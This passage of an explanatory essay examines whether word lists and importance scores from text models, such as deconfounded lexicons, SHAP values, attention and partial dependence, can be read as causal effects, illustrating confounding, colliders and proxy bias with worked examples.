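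Without adversarial training the figure was 64.5%, so the method had removed some of the information. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed everything. When an adversary performs at chance level, the encoder may only have hidden the information from that particular adversary. Words related to the confounders can therefore stay in a lexicon even when the training statistics look perfect.

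More recent work often replaces adversarial training with a formula, such as the LEACE method that *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applies to document encodings. These formulas remove only the information that a linear classifier could use. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the general problem, which includes nonlinear information, as largely open. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reports that earlier studies found these methods also remove information that the main task needs.

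### Complaints, courses and products

Pryzant and colleagues tested their networks on three collections:

| | Complaints | Courses | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 189,486 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 141,753 Stanford course offerings, 2010–2016 | 59,487 health products on the Japanese site Rakuten |
| Outcome | Response in under 15 days | Logarithm of enrolment | Logarithm of sales |
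| Confounders | Type of issue, financial product | Subject, level, requirements met, final exam, start time, days | Price, seller |

They compared four networks, two for each method (one using word counts and one using attention), with eight existing approaches. Some of the existing approaches, such as plain regression, the log-odds ratio and mutual information, measure how strongly a word is associated with the outcome and ignore the confounders. Others control for the confounders, including a regression that takes them as inputs, a residualizing regression and a mixed-effects regression.

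Each method produced 150-word lexicons from 500 random splits of the data into training and test sets. Pryzant and colleagues measured how much adding the lexicon to a regression on the confounders reduced test error, which estimates I(L). They also measured the average association between the lexicon's words and the confounders, where lower is better. Lexicons of 50, 250 and 500 words gave similar results.

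On complaints, the new networks did best overall, and deep residualization with word counts had the best ratio of error reduction to association with the confounders. Plain regression selected "fdcpa" and "hipaa", the names of two US laws closely tied to particular financial products. Mutual information avoided the confounders but selected words that added no predictive power. The top ten words from deep residualization included "ma'am", "honor", "submitted", "multiple" and "ago". Pryzant and colleagues interpret these words as signs that the writer respects the reader and has already tried to solve the problem.

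That interpretation is plausible, but the same top ten contains the full stop and the comma. Pryzant and colleagues suggest that several methods favoured longer, presumably more detailed, complaints by selecting punctuation. If so, the comma is a sign of length, and adding commas to a complaint would achieve nothing. Plain regression also selected "wells" and "fargo". The company wasn't one of the measured confounders, so nothing in any of the methods specifically discouraged selecting its name.

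On the course data, adversarial selection with attention performed best, but both the residualizing regression and the regression with confounders as inputs appeared to outperform deep residualization, the more flexible form of residualizing. This is a good reason for researchers to run the simple regressions first, especially as their weights are much easier to interpret.

The best-performing course lexicon included "future", "eating", "guest", "sexual", "research" and "project". Its words averaged 6.2 letters, compared with 9.3 for plain regression. Pryzant and colleagues connect the list with variety and with interests that all students share. But "eating" and "sexual" also describe what a course is about, and two courses in the same subject can cover very different topics. Adding "eating" to the description of a tax law course might therefore not have the effect the lexicon suggests.

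On the product listings, the new networks again reduced the error most and had the lowest association with the confounders. Adversarial selection chose Japanese markers of politeness, while residualizing regression chose several numbers and the name of a company that makes medical adhesives. The adversarial list also included the words for protein, soy, tablet and dessert, which name kinds of product, and the data didn't record this information. Pryzant and colleagues note that sellers tend to specialise, so controlling for the seller may partly make up for the missing information, though the word list suggests that this control was incomplete.

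All three comparisons test whether the networks find words that predict the outcome and are unrelated to the measured confounders. The networks were designed to do this, and the experiments are good evidence that they often do it better than the alternatives. None of the experiments tested whether rewriting a complaint or a course description would change the outcome.

### Pairs of adverts with the same landing page

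Pryzant, Sone and Basu (2018), in *Interpretable Neural Architectures for Attributing an Ad's Performance to its Writing Style*, used a stronger design. They collected about 118,000 search adverts for clothing, jobs and property, and measured each advert's click rate, the share of views over 90 days that led to a click. They chose the adverts in pairs that had the same landing page and targeting, with one advert at the 97.5th percentile of click rate and the other at the 2.5th. The measured confounder was the brand, which they identified by the customer's account and the address of the landing page.

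The pairing removes much of the confounding before training starts. If every landing page supplies one success for each failure, the brand can't predict which adverts succeed, so a famous shoe company's favourite phrases no longer look effective just because the company is famous. However, the sample contains only extreme cases, so we can learn little about ordinary adverts from the size of the differences.

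The study also tried to restore the missing sign. Its *directed* coefficient is

I′(L, x) = l̄o(L, x) × I(L)

where x is an outcome class, such as a high click rate, and l̄o is the average log-odds of that class among texts containing each lexicon word. Unfortunately, the log-odds come from raw counts that ignore the confounders. At the invented conference, 45% of the papers with "rigorous" get in, so its log-odds of acceptance are log(0.45/0.55) = −0.20. The directed coefficient would therefore be negative for a word that raises acceptance in both subjects. The paired adverts should largely escape this problem where brand is concerned, but other data might not.

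Pryzant, Sone and Basu changed the networks too. Their new adversarial version scores phrases of up to four words. Their new residualizing version has no nonlinear steps between the words and the text's contribution to the prediction, so they could multiply the weights along each path from a word to an outcome and add up the products. The result, a clear improvement on summing absolute weights, is a signed score equal to the amount by which adding the word raises the model's log-likelihood for that outcome.

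The table gives the fall in cross-entropy error from 50-word lexicons for high click rates:

| | Clothing | Jobs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| New residualizing network | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.032 |
| New adversarial network | 0.119 | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Earlier adversarial network | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.013 |
| Regression with confounders as inputs | 0.099 | 0.071 | 0.005 |
| Residualizing regression | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
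| Plain regression | 0.083 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

The new residualizing network is the most consistent, but an ordinary regression with the confounders as inputs does better on job adverts. The earlier adversarial network does poorly on clothing, and Pryzant, Sone and Basu suggest that unstable training or the loose link between attention and predictions may be the cause. When they switched off the parts of their new networks that control for confounders, I(L) fell significantly, but the association with the outcome barely changed.

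In the clothing data, retailers' names appeared in 23% of the words and phrases that plain regression selected, compared with 6.5% for the residualizing network and 8.5% for the new adversarial one. The lower percentages may not be entirely an improvement, because the adverts were paired so that every brand had equal numbers of good and bad ones. A brand's name can then predict success mainly by appearing more often in the better advert of a pair, so naming the brand may really attract clicks. An adversarial network would still tend to drop the name, because it reveals the brand.

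The successful adverts used phrases such as "official site" and "plus free shipping", which matched what the industry had learned from its own experiments. Popular items also scored highly, and Pryzant, Sone and Basu explain that their method "only controls for the confounders it is given". They had controlled for the brand but not for the advert's content, its position on the page or who saw it.

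### Removing confounders to predict better

Some researchers use the same techniques without trying to identify causes. Landeiro and Culotta want a classifier that still works when the link between the confounder and the outcome changes. In their example, a program detects smokers from their tweets. In the training data, 90% of the women and 50% of the men smoke, so the program learns to treat words that women use more often than men as signs of smoking. If only 10% of the women among later users smoke, the program will make many mistakes.

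Their method adds the confounder z to the inputs during training. When the classifier meets a new text x, z is unknown, so it averages over the possible values:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) × p(z)

This method has the same form as the adjustment formula. In a test on 6,000 Twitter users, it predicted whether each lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. When 90% of the New Yorkers in the training data were men, the method pushed the weights of "makeup", "bestie" and other gendered words close to zero but preserved most of the weight on "brooklyn" and "dodgers". When the link between gender and city changed most between the training and test data, the method was about 20 points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. When the link didn't change, the stronger version of the method lost about two points of accuracy.

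The weights in the cleaned-up word list should not be read as causal effects, even though the list looks just like a deconfounded lexicon. Writing "brooklyn" in a tweet doesn't move anyone to New York, and in the earlier *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), Landeiro and Culotta explicitly reject a causal reading of their classifier. The way they fit the model is another reason for caution. Logistic regression of this kind penalises large weights, and they weaken the penalty on the confounder so that the prediction relies more on it and less on the words. They choose how much to weaken it by balancing accuracy and robustness. The words' weights change with that choice, so they can't be estimates of any fixed effect.

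Researchers can also test a classifier's predictions on new data, which they can't do with causal claims. Landeiro and Culotta found that adjustment raised the F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, from 0.78 to 0.82 when the records of gender were correct, and that the benefit shrank as they added errors to those records. Adjusting for the reviewer's gender made predictions on Yelp reviews slightly worse, apparently because the reviews contained little trace of gender. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) studied clinical notes from several institutions and found that the benefit depended on how the text was encoded and on the direction of the shift.

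*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), now the standard software for this line of work, collects nineteen methods, including Landeiro and Culotta's adjustment and gradient reversal. Tan, Sheng and colleagues find that simply removing the correlation between the confounder and the outcome from the training data is still hard to improve on. The paired adverts followed the same principle.

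### From word lists to hypotheses

Recent systems often produce sentences or concepts instead of word lists, but they still have to adjust or residualize. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) start with features that a network has learned from encodings of the texts. A statistical model selects the features that best separate two groups, and a language model describes each one as a hypothesis. Without controls, such a system can select confounded features. For example, talk of national parks predicts a US politician's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states, although parks aren't a particularly partisan subject.

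Xu and colleagues residualize the outcome and every feature by subtracting the average within each group of texts that share the same confounders, and they give rare groups extra weight. They tested this on summaries of congressional bills, arranged so that they knew which differences the method should find. In the hardest setting, where the relevant topics were rare in one of the two groups, the method had an F1 score of 0.53. The same selection without controls scored 0.23, and a benchmark that used the true answers scored 0.68.

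The method assumes that a feature either raises the outcome in every group or lowers it in every group. If the direction varies, the differences can cancel out. To handle this, Xu and colleagues give each feature a separate weight for each group, and in their tests only this version recovered the reversed differences. But this version did worse than the uncontrolled selection when the relevant groups were rare, so a researcher needs some idea of the pattern before choosing a method. Xu and colleagues offer the resulting hypotheses as starting points for further research, not as causal claims.

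*Searching for What Matters* (2026) also residualizes only the outcome. Its agent proposes an explanation, and once the system accepts it, a regression removes from the outcome everything the accepted explanations can account for. The agent then looks for patterns in the residual. This avoids finding the same thing twice, but a new explanation that overlaps with an old one will look weaker than it is, just as "rigorous" shrank from 15 points to 9.6.

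*Glyph* (2026), a system that searches clinical records and images for concepts that predict an outcome, uses *double machine learning*, a flexible version of residualizing both sides. One model predicts the concept from the confounders, another predicts the outcome from them, and each case's predictions come from models trained on other cases. *Glyph* also selects some of the confounders automatically. For each outcome, it picks up to ten other concepts from those most strongly associated with that outcome, using a correlation threshold as a rule of thumb for which to allow. The threshold can't distinguish a confounder from a second measurement of the same concept, or from a *mediator*, a step through which the concept produces its effect. Controlling for a mediator removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

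## The argument from importance to causal effect, premise by premise

A model that controls for the measured confounders still produces only a list of predictors. Treating these predictors as causes requires a further argument. Pryzant and colleagues give one in the appendix of their 2018 paper, in a short proof about the informativeness coefficient, I(L). Its conclusion is narrower than a reader of their word lists might expect.

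### The proof

Take course descriptions as the texts and enrolment as the outcome. Each course has a potential outcome Y(t) for every description t that somebody could have written for it. T is the description it actually got, and C stands for the measured confounders, such as subject and level. The proof runs as follows:

1. Consistency: the recorded enrolment is the potential outcome for the actual description, so Y = Y(T).
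2. No unobserved confounding: among courses with the same C, which description occurs is independent of the potential outcomes.
3. Additivity: Y(t) = f_c(t) + ε. Here f_c(t) is what description t contributes for courses with confounders c, and ε is everything else about the course. A course keeps the same ε whatever its description.
4. Conclusion: if L is the whole text, so that L(T) = T, then I(L) equals the variation in the outcome that the text causes.

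That variation has an exact definition:

V = E[ Var( Y(T) | C, all Y(t) ) ]

Suppose we knew a course's enrolment under every possible description, so that only the choice of description was left to chance. We could then draw descriptions at random, each as often as it occurs for courses of that kind. If enrolment changed from draw to draw, the text would have an effect, and the variance in enrolment would measure its strength. V is the average of this variance over all courses. It therefore depends on how often people write each description, and a description that nobody uses adds nothing to it, however much that description would change enrolment.

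Pryzant and colleagues state that V and I(L) are equal but don't give the steps, which are short. Once we know C and all of a course's potential outcomes, ε is fixed and only f_C(T) can vary. Because there is no unobserved confounding, knowing the potential outcomes as well as C doesn't change the probability of any description. So V = E[Var(f_C(T) | C)].

As for I(L), it depends on the best prediction from the text and the confounders, which is

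E[Y | T, C] = f_C(T) + E[ε | T, C]

If there is no unobserved confounding, the average ε is the same for every description within a group of courses that share C. The last term is then constant within the group and adds no variance, so I(L) also equals E[Var(f_C(T) | C)].

The same steps show how a hidden confounder biases the result. If popular lecturers write livelier descriptions and nobody recorded the lecturer, the average ε is higher for lively descriptions, so part of I(L) comes from the lecturers' popularity rather than the text. At the invented conference, if the data didn't include the papers' subjects, the coefficient of "gan" would be 0.212² × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.011. That is three times the coefficient of "rigorous" with the subject recorded, although only "rigorous" has an effect. We can't rule out such a confounder from the texts and outcomes alone.

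### Readers who react differently

Additivity, which gets less attention than hidden confounding, is the assumption that replacing one text with another changes the outcome by the same amount for every case with the same confounders. The change may differ between subjects, because f_c has its own value for each c, but not between two courses with the same subject, level, timetable and other confounders.

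This rules out cases like the following. An advert shows a certain phrase to half its readers at random. The phrase would raise spending from $4 to $6 for half of all readers and lower it from $6 to $4 for the other half. Average spending is $5 with or without the phrase, so the phrase doesn't improve any prediction and I(L) is zero. Yet every reader's spending depends on the phrase, and V is 1, the variance of an amount that is equally likely to be 4 or 6.

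For a single word that occurs in a share p of the texts, with no other differences between texts, I(L) within a group is again p × (1 − p) times the square of the average effect. V uses the average of the squares instead:

V = p × (1 − p) × average of (effect²)

The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so I(L) can't exceed V. The two are equal when everyone in the group reacts alike. The same inequality holds for whole texts. Without additivity, I(L) is therefore only a lower bound on the variation that the text causes, and even that bound requires the assumption of no unobserved confounding.

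Additivity has to fail for most yes-or-no outcomes. A word can change a conference's decision on a paper by +1, 0 or −1, and additivity requires the same change for every paper in the subject. A word that raises the acceptance rate by 15 points violates additivity because it gets some papers accepted and makes no difference to others. In subject A, where "rigorous" appears in 20% of the reviews, I(L) is 0.0036. If the word never causes a rejection, it changes 15% of the decisions and V is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.024, more than six times as much. If it causes some acceptances and some rejections, it could change as many as 85% of the decisions with the same acceptance rates of 65% and 50%.

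Pryzant and colleagues studied three collections of text. In the consumer complaints, a response either came in time or didn't, so the additivity premise fails unless wording never affects the outcome or always decides it. Enrolment and sales could satisfy the premise. Pryzant and colleagues took logarithms of both, so additivity would mean that one text beats another by the same percentage in every comparable case. That is a strong claim for enrolment, because students choose courses for very different reasons.

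Data can partly test this premise. If it holds and there is no unobserved confounding, changing the text shifts the whole distribution of outcomes up or down without changing its shape. Suppose every reader would have spent $5 without the phrase, but with it half spend $6 and half spend $4. The average stays the same but the amounts spread out, so at least one of the two assumptions is false. However, the distribution can keep its shape even when the premise is false. If half the readers go from spending $4 to $6 and the other half from $6 to $4, the distribution stays the same even though the phrase has opposite effects on the two halves.

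Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, show a similar cancellation inside a model. They simulated an outcome that falls by 6 for each unit of one feature when a second feature is negative, and rises by 6 otherwise. A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) learned the pattern from 1,000 cases, but the plot of its average prediction against the first feature was almost flat. They advise drawing a separate curve for each case, which makes the rising and falling groups visible. This works because the second feature is one of the model's inputs. If nobody has recorded what separates the readers who like a phrase from those who dislike it, the separate curves will be flat too.

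How much this matters depends on the question. A seller who has to use one wording for everybody wants to know the average effect, so a coefficient of zero is the right answer for a phrase that pleases half the customers and annoys the rest equally. A psychologist asking whether wording affects people at all would wrongly conclude from that zero that it doesn't.

### From the whole text to a list of words

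Even if every premise holds, the conclusion applies only to the text as a whole. This is easy to miss because Pryzant and colleagues illustrate additivity with single words. In their example, using "eating" instead of "homework" in a description would always have the same impact on enrolment, given the confounders. But the theorem doesn't establish how much of the variation is due to "eating", which we would need to know for a lexicon to be useful.

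Suppose that in one subject half the course descriptions contain "guest", as in guest speakers, and that the word adds 20 students. The word "visiting" adds none, but it appears in 80% of the descriptions with "guest" and 20% of those without. Nothing else in the descriptions affects enrollment.

The coefficient of the whole text is 20² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100, which is correct. Courses with the word "visiting" have 0.8 × 20 = 16 extra students on average and courses without it have 0.2 × 20 = 4, a difference of 12. The coefficient of "visiting" alone is therefore 12² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 36, even though adding the word to a description would not increase enrolment.

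The proof breaks down here because the prediction from "visiting" averages over everything else in the description, and the rest of the description differs between courses with and without the word. "Guest" is a confounder for "visiting" that is itself in the text. For a lexicon, the argument therefore needs the extra premise that, among cases with the same measured confounders, nothing else in the text that affects the outcome varies with the lexicon words. Real writing almost never satisfies this premise, because a person who wants to sound polite or thorough will use many different words that have that effect.

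This confounder is observed, so it can be controlled for. Comparing only descriptions that both contain "guest" or both lack it gives "visiting" a difference of zero, and so does a regression with both words as inputs. Including every word as an input is harder, because hardly any two real texts differ in a single word. Controlling for more words, or for more variables of any kind, can also create false effects as well as remove them.

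### Getting the scores out of the model

Most word lists come from a network's importance scores, so a causal reading also requires that those scores correctly describe how the predictions depend on each word. Different scoring methods give different lists for the same network.

The methods disagree substantially on text. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared how the methods rank the words in a sentence. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. LIME's correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, while those of KernelSHAP, a common way of approximating SHAP scores, were between 0.2 and 0.4. Two closely related gradient methods scored only 0.61 for agreement on the top eleven words. The methods agreed more on tables of data than on text, and Krishna and colleagues suspect that disagreement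 grows with the number of features.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that these methods often compute different quantities, so we usually can't say which of two scores is correct until someone has said what the score is for. Their example of a hidden choice is how a method fills in features it treats as unknown. SHAP has two common versions. One draws the unknown features at random from a reference collection, regardless of the known ones. The other fills them in with values that typically occur with the known ones. The two versions agree when the features are independent of each other, but they can give different scores for text because its words are not independent.

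To see the difference, take the classifier at the invented conference that knows each paper's subject and makes no use of "gan", and a paper in subject A whose reviews contain the word. SHAP averages over the orders in which the two features could become known:

| | Typical values for unknown features | Random values for unknown features |
|---|---|---|
| "gan" becomes known first | from 45% to 56.7%: +11.7 | stays at 45%: 0 |
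| "gan" becomes known after the subject | stays at 60%: 0 | stays at 60%: 0 |
| Score for "gan" | +5.8 points | 0 |

The version with typical values gives 5.8 points to a word that the classifier doesn't use. The calculation is correct, but Molnar and colleagues explain that scores of this kind describe associations in the data, whereas scores that break the links between features describe the model's mechanism. A causal argument that relies on having the confounders in the model needs the second kind, because the first brings the confounding back in.

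Words can also get onto lists by chance. Molnar and colleagues calculate that if a researcher tests 50 useless features at the usual 5% significance level, the probability that at least one passes is about 92%. Among 10,000 useless words, about 500 would pass.

### What attention can contribute

Pryzant and colleagues built their attention-based networks with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads words in order. Jain and Wallace ran their main tests on networks of the same general design. Besides shifting attention between words, they checked whether the words with the most attention also changed the prediction most when removed. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.30 for film reviews, and for newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey it was 0.05 in one class and 0.14 in the other. The figures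 were only slightly higher when they compared attention with gradients.

Replacing the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately raised attention's agreement with gradients from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews, and from roughly 0.1 to 0.65 on the newsgroup posts. A likely reason is that an LSTM's representation of a word already contains information about the surrounding words, so a large share of attention at one position may reflect words a few positions away.

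In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted these correlations and disputed the rest. They trained versions of the networks that had to give every word equal attention. On the newsgroup posts, the F1 score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, so the network hardly needed to attend to some words more than others, and there was little for its attention shares to explain. On hospital notes of patients with and without diabetes, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

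Wiegreffe and Pinter then took the attention shares from the trained LSTM and used them as fixed weights in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, this gave an F1 score of 0.753, compared with 0.404 for equal weights. Shares from a network trained to match the original's predictions with different attention gave 0.503. The original shares evidently carry information about which words are useful. They also object that Jain and Wallace demand too much, because attention can offer *an* explanation without offering the only one.

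*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) questions whether attention must correlate with other scores to count as an explanation, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the matter as contested. But the two sides are closer on the argument here than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that attention helps locate useful words. Neither side shows that a word's share of attention equals the change in the prediction when the word is removed, and a share, like I(L), has no sign. It is reasonable to use attention to pick candidate words and then estimate their effects some other way.

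### When a model's curve is a causal effect

Partial dependence is a suitable quantity because its formula matches the adjustment formula. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, call the match a curious coincidence. Judea Pearl published the adjustment formula in 1993 for causal effects, and Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence in 2001 to visualise complicated models. Zhao and Hastie use Pearl's *back-door criterion* to work out when partial dependence can be read as a causal effect.

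In a causal graph, a back-door path is any route between the treatment and the outcome, in whatever direction its arrows point, that begins with an arrow into the treatment. The model's other inputs satisfy the criterion if

- none of them is a consequence of the treatment, and
- together they block every back-door path.

An input blocks a path if it is a link in a chain on that path (→ X →) or a common cause (← X →). For example, the subject blocks the path "gan" ← subject → acceptance because it is a common cause. A path through a *collider*, a variable with two arrows pointing into it (→ X ←), is blocked unless the model includes the collider or one of its consequences, which can open the path.

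Zhao and Hastie give an example in which X₄ is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, so the model has to include it. But X₄ is also a collider on a second path, treatment ← X₃ → X₄ ← X₅ → outcome. Including X₄ closes the first path but opens the second, so the model must also include X₃ or X₅. The analyst has to know the graph to see this, because no statistic about the model's accuracy would show it.

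Zhao and Hastie apply the method to 39,797 articles from the news site Mashable, with 58 features for predicting how often people shared each article. One feature measures how positive or negative the title is. Editors usually settle the title late in the publication process, so Zhao and Hastie treat all the other features as possible confounders and none as a consequence of the title. In the raw data, the most emotional titles are associated with up to 30% more shares. The effect estimated with partial dependence is no more than 10% and about equal for positive and negative titles.

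The smaller figure is more credible, but it depends on the 58 features blocking every back-door path. If editors write stronger titles for stories they expect to spread, and the features don't fully capture that expectation, part of the 10% comes from confounding too. Zhao and Hastie say their causal assumptions rest on their own judgement. They require a good predictive model, knowledge of the causal structure and a suitable plot. They recommend using the results as hypotheses for a more careful study, not as a replacement for an experiment.

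Consequences of the treatment also cause problems, as Zhao and Hastie's data on house prices around Boston show. Houses further from the main employment centres cost more on average, but when a model holds the district's other attributes fixed, including its crime rate, distance lowers the price. Zhao and Hastie interpret the first pattern as the total effect of location and the second as its direct effect, because location influences crime and crime influences prices. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves more generally that partial dependence shows only the direct effect on the model's output, with the other inputs left unchanged.

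Text has the same problem. A reviewer who has called a paper "rigorous" may then recommend acceptance to be consistent. If the model also takes the recommendation as an input, partial dependence leaves out any effect "rigorous" has through the recommendation. But if the recommendation only reflects the reviewer's prior opinion of the paper, it is a confounder and the model should include it. We can't tell from the finished review which case applies.

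### Controls that create an effect

Molnar and colleagues state the condition for a causal reading in nearly the same terms: the model must predict well and its remaining inputs must be a valid set to adjust for. They then show how little good prediction achieves without the second part. They simulated an outcome y and five features and fitted a linear model:

ŷ = 0.329x₁ + 0.323x₂ − 0.327x₃ + 0.342x₄ + 0.334x₅

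The model explains 94% of the variation in the outcome, and its five weights are nearly equal in size. But only x₁ and x₂ cause y, so changing any of the other three variables would not change y.

Consequences of y naturally help to predict it, but the negative weight on x₃ is more surprising. It fits a structure in which y causes x₄ and x₅, and x₃ is a separate cause of one of them. Including x₃ then helps to separate y's contribution to that feature from x₃'s. Statisticians call a feature like x₃ a *suppressor*.

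Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, explain the problem with an example that has just two features. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose, G, to find out whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). The patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast and has eaten an amount C of carbohydrate. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise

In the whole population, the amount of carbohydrate a patient ate at breakfast (C) is independent of whether the patient has diabetes (Y). This changes among patients with the same reading. With the values Martin and Haufe chose (15% of patients have diabetes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10), a patient with a reading of 135 who ate 20 units of carbohydrate has a 99.9% probability of diabetes. For a patient with the same reading who ate 100 units, the probability is 0.3%, because the breakfast already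 explains the high reading.

This prediction is exactly right, but its explanation is easy to misread. With two features, the Shapley value of C is the average of two changes in the predicted probability: the change from learning C alone, which is zero, and the change from learning C when G is already known, which is negative for a large breakfast. A large breakfast therefore gets a negative score, and a careless reader would conclude that it protects against diabetes. Glucose is a collider, meaning that breakfast and diabetes both affect it, and controlling for it created the association between them.

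Measured confounders in text studies can do this too. Suppose that gushing product descriptions have no effect on sales but disappoint buyers, who then leave lower star ratings. Good products get higher ratings and sell better. Among products with the same rating, those with gushing descriptions must on average be better, because they reached that rating despite disappointing buyers. An analyst who controls for the rating will therefore find that gushing descriptions go with higher sales, while one who leaves it out will correctly find no association.

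Martin and Haufe's remedy is to intervene on the other features instead of observing them. Ordinary Shapley values use the change in the average outcome when feature X becomes known among cases with given values of the other features S, or E[Y | X, S] − E[Y | S]. Their *causal context* version uses

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where do(S) means that someone sets the features S by force, which cuts the arrows leading into them. If a doctor could fix a patient's glucose at 135, the reading would no longer carry information about diabetes or breakfast. The false link between the two disappears, and breakfast gets a score of zero. Glucose keeps its positive score, and knowing about the breakfast still makes the glucose reading more informative.

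In a second simulation, a high body mass index increases the risk of diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values give it a negative score because the model also uses the patient's blood sugar as an input, but the new version gives it a positive score.

A score from this method still does not measure a feature's effect on the outcome. Glucose gets a high score although, in the example, diabetes raises glucose, not the reverse. The method also does not remove ordinary confounding. The word "gan" would still score 5.8 points, because learning about that word alone reveals the subject. An earlier variant, do-Shapley, intervenes on the scored feature as well and would give "gan" zero. Martin and Haufe criticise do-Shapley because it gives every feature zero when the features are consequences of the outcome. But zero is the right score in that case for someone who wants to know what would change the outcome.

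The method also has serious practical limits for text. The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, and each combination requires newly trained models, so the method can't handle a vocabulary of thousands of words without approximations. Each feature must also mean the same thing in every case, which Martin and Haufe note isn't true of the pixels in an image. It isn't true of many words either. Finally, somebody has to supply a causal graph that contains every confounder.

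In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn the causal graph from the data. Their program tests which features become independent once others are known, draws a graph that fits the results, and adjusts each feature's score according to its estimated causal effect. In one simulation, smoking and stress increase both lung cancer risk and coffee drinking, but coffee is harmless. KernelSHAP scored coffee at 1.95 and smoking at 3.24. Causal SHAP scored coffee at 0 and smoking at 5.35, close to the 5.22 that smoking received when they left coffee out of the model.

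This would also give "gan" a score of zero, provided the data include the papers' subjects. Ng and colleagues assume that no hidden variable influences the data. If the subjects were missing, their program would detect an association between "gan" and acceptance that no test on the remaining features could remove.

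## Why hidden confounding cannot be tested for in the data

Partial dependence, Causal SHAP and the proof about the informativeness coefficient all assume that the data include every confounder. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2019) calls this assumption untestable because it concerns all the potential outcomes of a case, and we observe only one of them.

### Two worlds with the same table

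Suppose a conference receives 400 papers on one subject, and the reviews of half of them contain a certain word. The conference accepts 60% of those 200 papers and 40% of the other 200.

In one possible world, a particular word in a review sways the committee and raises a paper's chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points. Reviewers use the word without regard to anything else that affects the decision.

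In world two, the word has no effect on acceptance. Reviewers like half the papers, but nobody records which ones. The conference accepts 75% of the papers reviewers like and 25% of the others, whatever words the reviews contain. Reviewers use the word for 70% of the papers they like and 30% of those they don't.

| World two | Reviews contain the word | Reviews do not contain the word |
|---|---|---|
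| Liked | 105 of 140 accepted (75%) | 45 of 60 accepted (75%) |
| Not liked | 15 of 60 accepted (25%) | 35 of 140 accepted (25%) |
| All papers | 120 of 200 accepted (60%) | 80 of 200 accepted (40%) |

An analyst sees only the bottom row, which is the same in both worlds, so anything the analyst calculates from it is also the same, including regression weights, importance scores and prediction error on new papers. The informativeness coefficient, for example, is 0.01 in both. More papers would make the estimates of 60% and 40% more precise, but they wouldn't help the analyst tell which world the data came from.

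Many other sets of outcomes fit the same row. Nobody knows how many of the 200 papers without the word would have been accepted with it, so if every review contained the word, the conference might accept between 120 and 320 of the 400 papers. By the same reasoning, if no review contained it, the conference might accept between 80 and 280. The average effect of the word could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +60 percentage points. D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, calls a set of answers that fit the data equally well an *ignorance region*.

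An experiment that added or deleted the word at random before the committee read the reviews would distinguish the two worlds, because the gap would stay at 20 points in world one and disappear in world two. Without such an experiment, the analyst needs information that isn't in the table and some assumption about what that information means.

### Text as a stand-in for the confounder

If the conference had recorded the reviewers' opinions, adjusting for them would give the right answer in either world. When the confounder is missing, researchers often look for a proxy, and text is a popular source. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) reviews a dozen papers that use text to adjust for confounding. One estimates the effect of drinking on students' success at college. Lacking demographic data, it adjusts for the earlier tweets of more than 63,000 students.

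Using text to adjust for a confounder works only if the text contains the confounder and the analyst's method extracts it. Keith and colleagues describe two ways to extract it. Some researchers name the confounder in advance, such as a person's occupation, and measure it with a word list or a trained classifier. Others condense the whole text into a few numbers and assume that these capture every confounder. Keith and colleagues caution against using the second approach without human checks, because nobody can then diagnose the errors. They also ask whether a text might contain both confounders and colliders, in which case adjusting for all of it could remove one bias and add another.

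Even a good proxy leaves more confounding than its accuracy suggests. Suppose each reviewer in world two sends the editor a short note before writing the review, and a classifier predicts from the note whether the reviewer likes the paper. The classifier is right for 80% of the liked papers and 80% of the others, and its mistakes are unrelated to the word or the decision.

The classifier marks 200 papers as liked. Of these, 124 have the word, and reviewers like 112 of them, or 90%. The other 76 lack the word, and reviewers like only 48 of them, or 63%. So among papers with the same mark, the word still indicates the reviewer's opinion. The acceptance rates are 70.2% with the word and 56.6% without it, a gap of 13.6 points, and the gap is the same among the papers marked as not liked. Adjusting for the proxy removes only about a third of the original 20-point gap. A classifier with 90% accuracy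 would still leave a gap of 8 points.

Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding*, give a general formula for this leftover bias. Let U be the confounder, w the value of the proxy, and m(t, u) the average outcome for cases with treatment t and confounder u. Then

bias(w) = ( E[m(1, U) | T = 1, w] − E[m(1, U) | w] ) − ( E[m(0, U) | T = 0, w] − E[m(0, U) | w] )

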